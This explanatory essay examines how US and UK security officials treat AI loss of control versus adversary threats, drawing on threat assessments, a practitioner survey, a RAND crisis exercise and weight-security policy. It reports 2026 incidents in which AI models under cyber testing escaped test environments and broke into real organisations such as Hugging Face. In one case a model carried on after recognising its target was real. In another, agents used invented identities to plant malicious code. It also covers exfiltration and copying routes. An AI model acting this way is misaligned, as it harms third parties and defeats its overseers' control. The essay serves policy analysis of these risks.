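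*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed by Pat Harrigan (2026), a congressman from North Carolina, and dated 16 June, would amend the next defence bill. It would add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 that coordinates the Pentagon's work on AI. The amendment defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of fields, and would require the department to divide it into tiers according to the most important capabilities. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking, and two that describe what a model may do by itself, "model autonomy" and "strategic deception".

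Under the amendment, the government would use the tiers largely to compete with China. The tiers would guide what intelligence agencies collect, what the Pentagon buys and how the country competes in advanced AI. A team of analysts would track the progress of China and other adversaries, write classified assessments at least once a year, and keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes and the people who run them. No similar team would track failures in American models, so deception by the Pentagon's own model might go unnoticed while analysts searched for it in a Chinese one.

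Other parts of the amendment would apply even if no adversary were involved. The Pentagon would hold exercises on crises that advanced AI could cause, plan how to work with developers and data-centre owners during such a crisis, and look for gaps in its legal powers. Generals and admirals would take a course whose five topics include "safety, alignment, and control challenges". Harrigan would also have the Pentagon assess whether to build AGI itself in a secure, centralised project. Such a project might protect a model from Chinese spies, but it would not make the model better aligned.

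The steering committee is required by law, but the amendment is only one congressman's proposal. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may vote on, and anything the House adds can still be dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

### Whether the agencies' remit explains the pattern

The assessments contain little about misalignment, and the simplest explanation is that the subject is not the agencies' job. According to ODNI, the law behind the annual report calls for a report on "worldwide threats to the national security of the U.S.", which need not come from enemies. But other laws direct the agencies' attention abroad. The National Security Act defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people, which is very close to the threat formula. The 2026 foreword also refers to warning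 policymakers about changes in "adversary intent and capabilities".

The U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment covers events inside the United States mostly when they have a foreign connection. The 2026 edition includes fentanyl deaths because foreign cartels supply the drug, and attacks by Americans because foreign terrorists inspired them. The 2024 edition even covered unexplained symptoms among American officials in Cuba and elsewhere, though most agencies had concluded that a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible. The agencies had investigated those cases because people suspected a foreign adversary. A misaligned model from an American company might never raise that suspicion.

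Remit only partly explains how much a document says about loss of control. The 2024 memorandum, the AI Action Plan and Trump's June 2026 memorandum have wider remits and say more about it. The June 2026 memorandum requires AI in national security to be steerable and controllable. The two National Security Strategies do not mention loss of control, although a president can put anything in them. The omission must reflect a choice about priorities or a failure to think of the subject.

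Remit doesn't fully explain how the assessments treat AI either, because they have covered pandemics and, until 2025, climate change. The agencies produced the 2025 and 2026 editions under the same law, president and director, yet they said nothing about human control of AI in 2025 and included two warnings about it in 2026. The change may have come from their decision to stop arranging the report by actor, or from the large advances in AI that year, but the remit evidently allows the subject. The report's focus on the coming year doesn't rule it out, since the missile forecast runs to 2035.

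The other explanation is that the documents shape what policymakers think the danger is. A senator who learned about AI only from the 2025 assessment would have good reason to fund competition with China but no reason to fund alignment research. If an assessment omits a danger, agencies may also not collect information about it, leaving the next year's analysts with nothing to report.

Threat assessments plausibly influence policy, but the public record gives this only weak support. The president's strategy seems to have at least partly shaped the 2026 assessment, since Gabbard told the Senate that the assessment followed the strategy's structure of priorities. Kozlowskyj expects the assessment to lose influence because the administration has been cutting the kind of research that the assessment treats as vital. Harrigan's interest in autonomy and deception probably did not come from the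 threat assessments, which had never listed either as a capability to track. A more likely source is AI developers' safety frameworks, which his amendment directs the Pentagon to review.

An omission is also poor evidence of what analysts believe. The 2025 edition named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure. As Kozlowskyj points out, the 2026 edition names neither, and it is hard to believe the agencies have lost interest in them. The 2026 edition also leaves out AI's role in disinformation, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024. Defense One notes that the administration had since dismantled government efforts against disinformation. So a danger can be left out of the report for political reasons, even when foreign adversaries are behind it.

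The public record on this risk may be incomplete, because ODNI offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. The agencies may already have written a detailed estimate of how an American AI system could escape control, or they may have written nothing on the subject.

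## How security officials respond when no adversary is behind the danger

A public threat assessment shows what an agency chose to publish, but it is weaker evidence of what officials think about AI or what they would do if a domestic system escaped its operators' control. The best evidence on both points dates from 2025 and 2026, when researchers surveyed security practitioners and ran crisis exercises, and AI models being tested attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

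### What security practitioners fear

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology. Of these, 87 per cent work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

When respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72 per cent included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second, at 51 per cent. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third with security flaws in those systems, at 39 per cent each.

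However, a danger can rank below another and still seem likely. The respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of them said at least 10 per cent. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent.

Some of that spread probably comes from the wording. "Outside human control" could describe a permanent takeover or an agent that ignores its instructions for a few hours, and the latter is almost certain to happen. Other answers suggest that many respondents had something survivable in mind. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent.

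Nuclear weapons were the main exception to the focus on enemies. The 42 people who answered that part of the survey worried most about mistaken or ambiguous advice from AI systems and about officers trusting the systems too readily under time pressure, with 62 per cent placing each among the top three risks. In written comments, they feared an unintended launch caused by a false warning more than a deliberate strike. Experience may explain this. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. People who work on nuclear weapons have studied such accidents for decades, while most other security officials have had no comparable scare with AI.

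The survey has serious limits as a guide to the whole security establishment. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. All respondents were based in the United States, and 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the project as a partner. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who consider AI an important issue.

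That bias makes the 33 per cent figure doubtful but strengthens the finding about misuse. People with a special interest in AI risk probably rank loss of control higher than their colleagues do, and even they ranked misuse well ahead of it.

In the survey's foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired Air Force general write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and the acceptable level. Of those, 61 per cent did so, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of the full sample.

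### Warnings that nobody has to act on

The respondents were more worried about institutions than about technology. Fifty-nine per cent chose the speed of response as one of the biggest gaps in America's defences against AI threats, 48 per cent chose laws and regulations, and 38 per cent chose coordination between government and companies.

Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level abilities in every field, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. Several wrote that a warning would achieve little because officials have no rule or threshold for responding to one. The institute had already proposed a scale of warning levels for this purpose. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say respondents "were clear" that no mechanism exists for acting on a sign of lost control, but they base this on optional written comments and do not report how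 many people made the point.

The 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions also considered whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. None were highly confident. About half said it would depend entirely on how the system had been built, and 26 per cent were not confident or thought it might be impossible.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

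People who say they take a danger seriously may still overlook it in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that comes close to testing this. The RAND Corporation ran it four times with different players over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

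In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

In all four runs, the players discussed who had done it, and particularly whether China was involved. Their advice depended on the answer.

| Suspected cause | What the players favoured | What they would want from China |
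|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China would be the enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Locking down networks before the agent could spread | Rapid and close cooperation |

The players realised that they could not do all of this at once. If the United States mobilised against China, it could hardly expect Chinese help with an AI agent spreading through the world's networks.

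An invented example shows the value of attribution. Suppose the players think there is a 60 per cent chance that China is responsible and a 40 per cent chance that the cause is a rogue AI. Mobilising leads to a loss of 20 if China did it and 100 if an AI did. Cooperating with China leads to a loss of 80 if China did it and 30 if an AI did. The expected loss is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52 from mobilising and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 from cooperating. They should therefore mobilise, despite a 40 per cent chance of making a disastrous mistake. If they could establish the cause first, the expected loss would fall to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24. Waiting would be worthwhile unless the delay added more than 28 to the expected loss, as it might if an AI was copying itself in the meantime.

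The players wanted to act rather than wait, and said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. But they also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

### What changed in the second turn

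The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, and that the agents are still spreading, have taken over factories and have no known motive.

In every run, the players now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted officials to have set up a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis. They also wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would disable electronics of every kind.

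In some requests, players treated the AI much like a human enemy, asking for an analysis of its psychology, ways to communicate with it, and rules of engagement. Other requests were closer to disaster planning, such as backup systems for finance, food and health care. Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to organise a response.

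The players had no plan for most of this. They did not know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or how a shutdown would affect the economy. In two of the runs, they discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some players thought civilians might be asked to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

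Critics of threat assessment expect officials to keep looking for an enemy after the evidence points elsewhere. Players in RAND's game did not do this, but they had little opportunity because they were told in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. The habit would do the most damage when officials have to choose between a Chinese attack and a malfunction with only weak evidence for either.

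The design may also have influenced whom the players suspected. In RAND's summary of the first turn, the government is already considering military options against "implicated state actors", as well as ways to contain AI agents. Only 17 of the 50 players were serving or former officials, and 11 of those played in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues present the results as an initial view, and the exercise is better evidence of which plans are missing than of how a real cabinet would behave.

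### The incidents of July and August 2026

A much smaller incident in July 2026 resembled RAND's first turn. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and obtained credentials and internal data. The survey had closed the day before, so the incident cannot have influenced the answers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) treats the break-in as a crime by an unknown "attacker". The company had reported it to law enforcement but did not know which model was involved. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely available one with no restrictions. In both cases, somebody would presumably have been using the model to carry out the attack.

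Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, and they had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack, whose source had been unknown, came from an American company's experiment. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". It later said the models had also used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services.

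Another disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came on 30 July. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

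Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and it found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. This is a fair account of how the incidents began, but it is less convincing for the oldest of the three models, which recognised that one target was real and carried on. The newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

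Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that tested Anthropic's Mythos 5. The worst case was the attempt to use invented identities to get malicious code accepted. No model had escaped, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In some runs, AISI had set the task up wrongly, so that it appeared to the agent to have no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

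The last case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An American security firm was testing it with software from AISI, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026), though headlines described a Chinese model escaping its test environment. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that Kimi K3 did not break into anyone else's systems.

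All these cases come from tests of cybersecurity skills, and in most of them people had told the models to hack something and had removed safeguards that protect the public versions. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary work. But nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to attack Hugging Face, and nobody at AISI wanted an agent to deceive a stranger, so an investigator who looked only for a person with a motive would not have found one.

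### How governments classified the incidents

American officials reacted quickly, but they had to decide what kind of problem they faced. Many treated it as a cyberattack. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection asked OpenAI for a briefing in early August. On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

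Other officials treated the Hugging Face breach as possible misconduct by OpenAI. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Mack, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, 2026). Such demands often precede an investigation or a lawsuit. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 10 September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (The News International, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face*, 2026).

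*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) finds that existing law may give no clear answer when an AI agent hacks a computer, and describes a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Federal Trade Commission rules or a new law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, dates from 1986 and mostly punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. A prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the model's break-in, and cannot charge the model itself. The threat formula has much the same difficulty with intent.

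Some politicians did describe the problem as a loss of control. Hawley's letter referred to "AI models going rogue", and the Senate subcommittee he leads is responsible for disaster management, which deals with many dangers nobody intends. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator set safety rules. ABC News notes that members of both parties want more safeguards, but that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have failed over the years.

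How officials classify a danger can also depend on whose model it is. NIST evaluated Kimi K3 and reported, in a page last updated a week after news of the model's escape, that it could attack small, weakly defended networks "when directed to do so". A reader who saw only that sentence would worry about misuse, because it describes the model as a tool for a human attacker. But this is a natural way to report a test of hacking skill, so it does not show that NIST overlooked the danger of the model acting without direction.

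Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that harm may come from capable agents exceeding their authority during internal work, as well as from people misusing public models, and called this "a shift in the risk landscape". On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would seek an international agreement on human oversight and the disclosure of incidents when it leads the G20 in 2027.

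### Whether officials fail to see the danger or lack a procedure

Security officials who know about AI evidently recognise the danger in general. The survey respondents considered a loss of control quite likely, and politicians in both countries have spoken about it openly. Recognising it during an incident is harder. Hugging Face is a company, not a government agency, but most security professionals would probably have given the same first explanation as it did.

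That explanation was a reasonable guess. If 999 of every 1,000 break-ins have a person behind them, an investigator who starts by looking for a person will nearly always be right. The guess becomes dangerous if it leads to retaliation or if the investigator stops looking once a plausible suspect turns up. Hugging Face admitted it did not know which model was responsible, and nobody retaliated.

The mystery ended after five days because OpenAI had noticed unusual activity on its own systems and came forward. In Anthropic's case, the organisations it reached had noticed nothing, and the earliest incidents stayed hidden for about three months. Outside investigators may therefore depend on a developer to keep good records, search them and disclose what it finds. Van Hollen's request suggests that federal agencies still lacked information they needed.

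The evidence for a missing procedure is stronger, but it does not apply to every kind of incident. AISI stopped its tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, using an ordinary security procedure that did not require it to work out what the agent wanted. It could do this because it ran the test and controlled the machines. Anthropic and OpenAI could likewise halt tests or lock away a model on their own authority.

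Hugging Face had no such control over the models attacking it. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff had to run a freely available model on their own computers instead. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

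RAND's players faced the same difficulty on a national scale. The dangerous systems belonged to many companies, some of them foreign, and the players did not know how to get them all switched off. They suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, but in two runs they worried about security and civil rights, since anyone who gained control of the switches could misuse them.

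## Whether concern about stolen models displaces work on misalignment

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without its developer's permission. Security officials find this danger easy to assess because they can name the likely thieves, see what they would gain, and use familiar defences such as vetting and network monitoring. Agencies and companies may therefore guard models against spies and neglect what the models might do on their own.

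Concern about stolen models would displace work on misalignment only if that work lost staff, money or computing power it would otherwise have had. A minister who starts to talk more about model theft may still fund as much alignment research as before.

### Guarding the weights

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The files described chips and data centres rather than model weights, but the case had the culprit, motive and foreign beneficiary that analysts look for in a threat.

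Much of the current vocabulary for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. Weights embody what a developer has spent on data, algorithms and computing power, so a thief gets the benefit of all three. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains that it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which of them each kind of attacker could manage. RAND then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

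- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders
- **SL4:** routine operations by the most capable state agencies
- **SL5:** the same agencies' top-priority operations

RAND advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. It thought companies would need government help to reach SL5.

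Protection still seems to fall well short of that. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading developers are between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is an informed guess, because developers do not publish their levels. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, but that is not evidence that any data centre meets it.

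The value of stealing a model also depends on how far ahead it is of models that anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable Chinese models were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Stealing a leading closed model would therefore give a thief a shorter lead than before, at least in hacking.

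### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. The weights never leave the developer's computers, so RAND's levels offer little protection. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this in early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

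It is debatable whether this is theft. The accounts broke Anthropic's terms of use, but American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Distillation can also spread misalignment. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", a model became misaligned after training on innocuous-looking lists of numbers generated by a misaligned model. This happened only when both models came from the same or a very similar starting model, which a foreign rival would not usually have. Still, an investigator who determined only who copied a model would miss any faults that came with it.

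### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner connected theft, rivalry and alignment in his essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's alignment team until the company dismissed him earlier that year. He thought it plausible that AI systems could do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that huge numbers of copies might then make ten years of progress in one. Developers would have to learn to align systems smarter than themselves during this period, which he considered possible but easy to get badly wrong. He also thought the leading companies' security was so poor that China could steal their discoveries, and that in the short run their research methods were worth even more than the model weights.

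Suppose the leading developer needs six months to check a new system before using it to build the next. If it is eight months ahead, it can finish the checks and still lead by two. If spies reduce the lead to one month, the developer must skip most of the checks or fall behind. On this argument, security gives developers time to work on alignment, provided they use it that way.

Governments took up rivalry with China and AI security more readily than alignment. The American proposal for an AI Manhattan Project came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and Congress later required a security framework for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. The AI Action Plan of 2025 did, however, recommend research on controlling AI. These events do not show that Aschenbrenner persuaded anyone. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, well before he wrote.

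### What the renamed institutes were told to do

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine every kind of AI risk. According to eWeek, the government's list of risks ranged from social harms to humanity losing control of AI completely. At a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The UK government announced that the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would gain a team on criminal misuse and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work "won't change", but every danger in the announcement involved a human perpetrator. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might also come "from the models themselves". In a statement published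 as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he called the institute critical to dealing with them. Loss of control was still part of the institute's work, although the publicity no longer mentioned it.

The American institute changed more. Under President Biden it had worked on defining AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it should study. CAISI would also assess international competition and look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI. It would look for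 vulnerabilities in American systems too, but the list of tasks mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an American advocacy group, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk towards speed and global competitiveness. The list of tasks fits Carvao's reading better. But neither the British nor the American government's announcement mentioned stolen weights. If misalignment became a lower priority, it was because Britain gave more weight to misuse and the United States to competition.

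### The pause in cryptography research

A clearer case of fear of theft became public in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked them to pause such research. Google also paused its work, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google since November.

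The reported fears were about other countries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's public notice, which warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The rules under discussion would also restrict people, by requiring researchers to have security clearances, making it harder for customers to use AI to look for weaknesses, and letting the NSA see important findings first.

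No official in these accounts mentions that a model might exploit a weakness on its own initiative. Yet OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that July, and a model that could defeat encryption would be much harder to contain.

The episode shows which danger came to mind first, but it is poor evidence that concern about theft displaced work on misalignment. Foreign spies have an obvious use for broken codes, so it was reasonable to think of them. Nobody has reported that alignment researchers lost money or staff. Because it feared theft, the government also got leading developers to stop a dangerous line of research, a step that people worried about misalignment often ask for. According to VandeHei, the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Its reasons are unclear but could include misalignment.

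One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working, the pause may have erased about two-thirds of that lead in cryptography. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

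### How guarding against thieves limits a misaligned model

Some protections work whether a spy tries to steal a model's weights or the model tries to copy itself. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of the field, lists a rogue system's escape among the dangers that better security should prevent. One such protection is a cap on the data that can leave a data centre. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 20 gigabytes a day, the model could still send out more than 3 billion words of text daily, but copying all its weights would take at least 100 days, which gives the operators time to notice. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025.

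Preventing theft also keeps a model where its developer can monitor and correct it. A thief can train away a model's refusals, and a developer who later discovers a misaligned goal can't repair or switch off the stolen copy.

Security work has also uncovered misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Tests of models' hacking skill revealed the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of summer 2026. Developers and governments run these tests largely because they fear human hackers. An alignment team with no interest in hacking might not have found the incidents.

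A misaligned model could do harm without leaving its developer's servers. An agent with permission to edit software could insert a fault with a few lines of code, and a cap on outgoing data would not stop it. SL5 would protect a model from theft by the most capable spies, but it would not prevent the model from misusing the access its operators had given it.

### Where the two aims conflict

Preventing theft and studying misalignment conflict most directly over secrecy. Giving fewer people access to model weights, as RAND advises, makes theft harder, but outside researchers often need the weights to look for hidden objectives. The cryptography pause shows how far restrictions could go. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers from other countries may find their own work classified and lose access to it. A similar clearance rule for alignment research would exclude many of the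 people who do it.

Developers could let outsiders work inside a secure facility, as governments do with classified documents, but someone needs the power to require it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company that preferred not to share could cite security as its reason.

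Poor security is a reason to slow down until it improves, because if China can steal whatever American companies build, building it faster gives China better models sooner. Theft is therefore not a very good argument for racing, though people also use it as one. Good security could make racing more tempting, because the winner would keep its lead.

### What the budgets and outputs show

The two institutes offer the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison.

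| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Money before | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, in 2023 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 |
| Money after | A £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, raised to £27 million with partners' help by February 2026 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 |
| Published work before | Tests of hacking, chemistry, biology, safeguards and autonomous tasks | Tests of two American models, run jointly with Britain |
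| Published work after | Tests of self-copying and sabotage, and a report on its own agents' misconduct | Assessments of Chinese models, and examples of models cheating on tests |

In Britain, work on misalignment grew after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Two months after the change, the institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. By the end of 2025, it reported that models' success rates on its self-copying tests had risen from about 5 to 60 per cent in two years. The institute's alignment fund was also set up after the renaming. Nothing in the record suggests that the fund would have been larger under the old name, though that is possible.

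The American figures show neglect more clearly than displacement. Congress gave the centre the same small sum before and after the renaming, while the technology it was supposed to test advanced enormously. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would authorise $20 million a year and put "Security" into the centre's name. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It may be continuing some of the work in secret.

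The clearest case of displacement happened at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised its alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team the following May. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought the company was neglecting both alignment and security.
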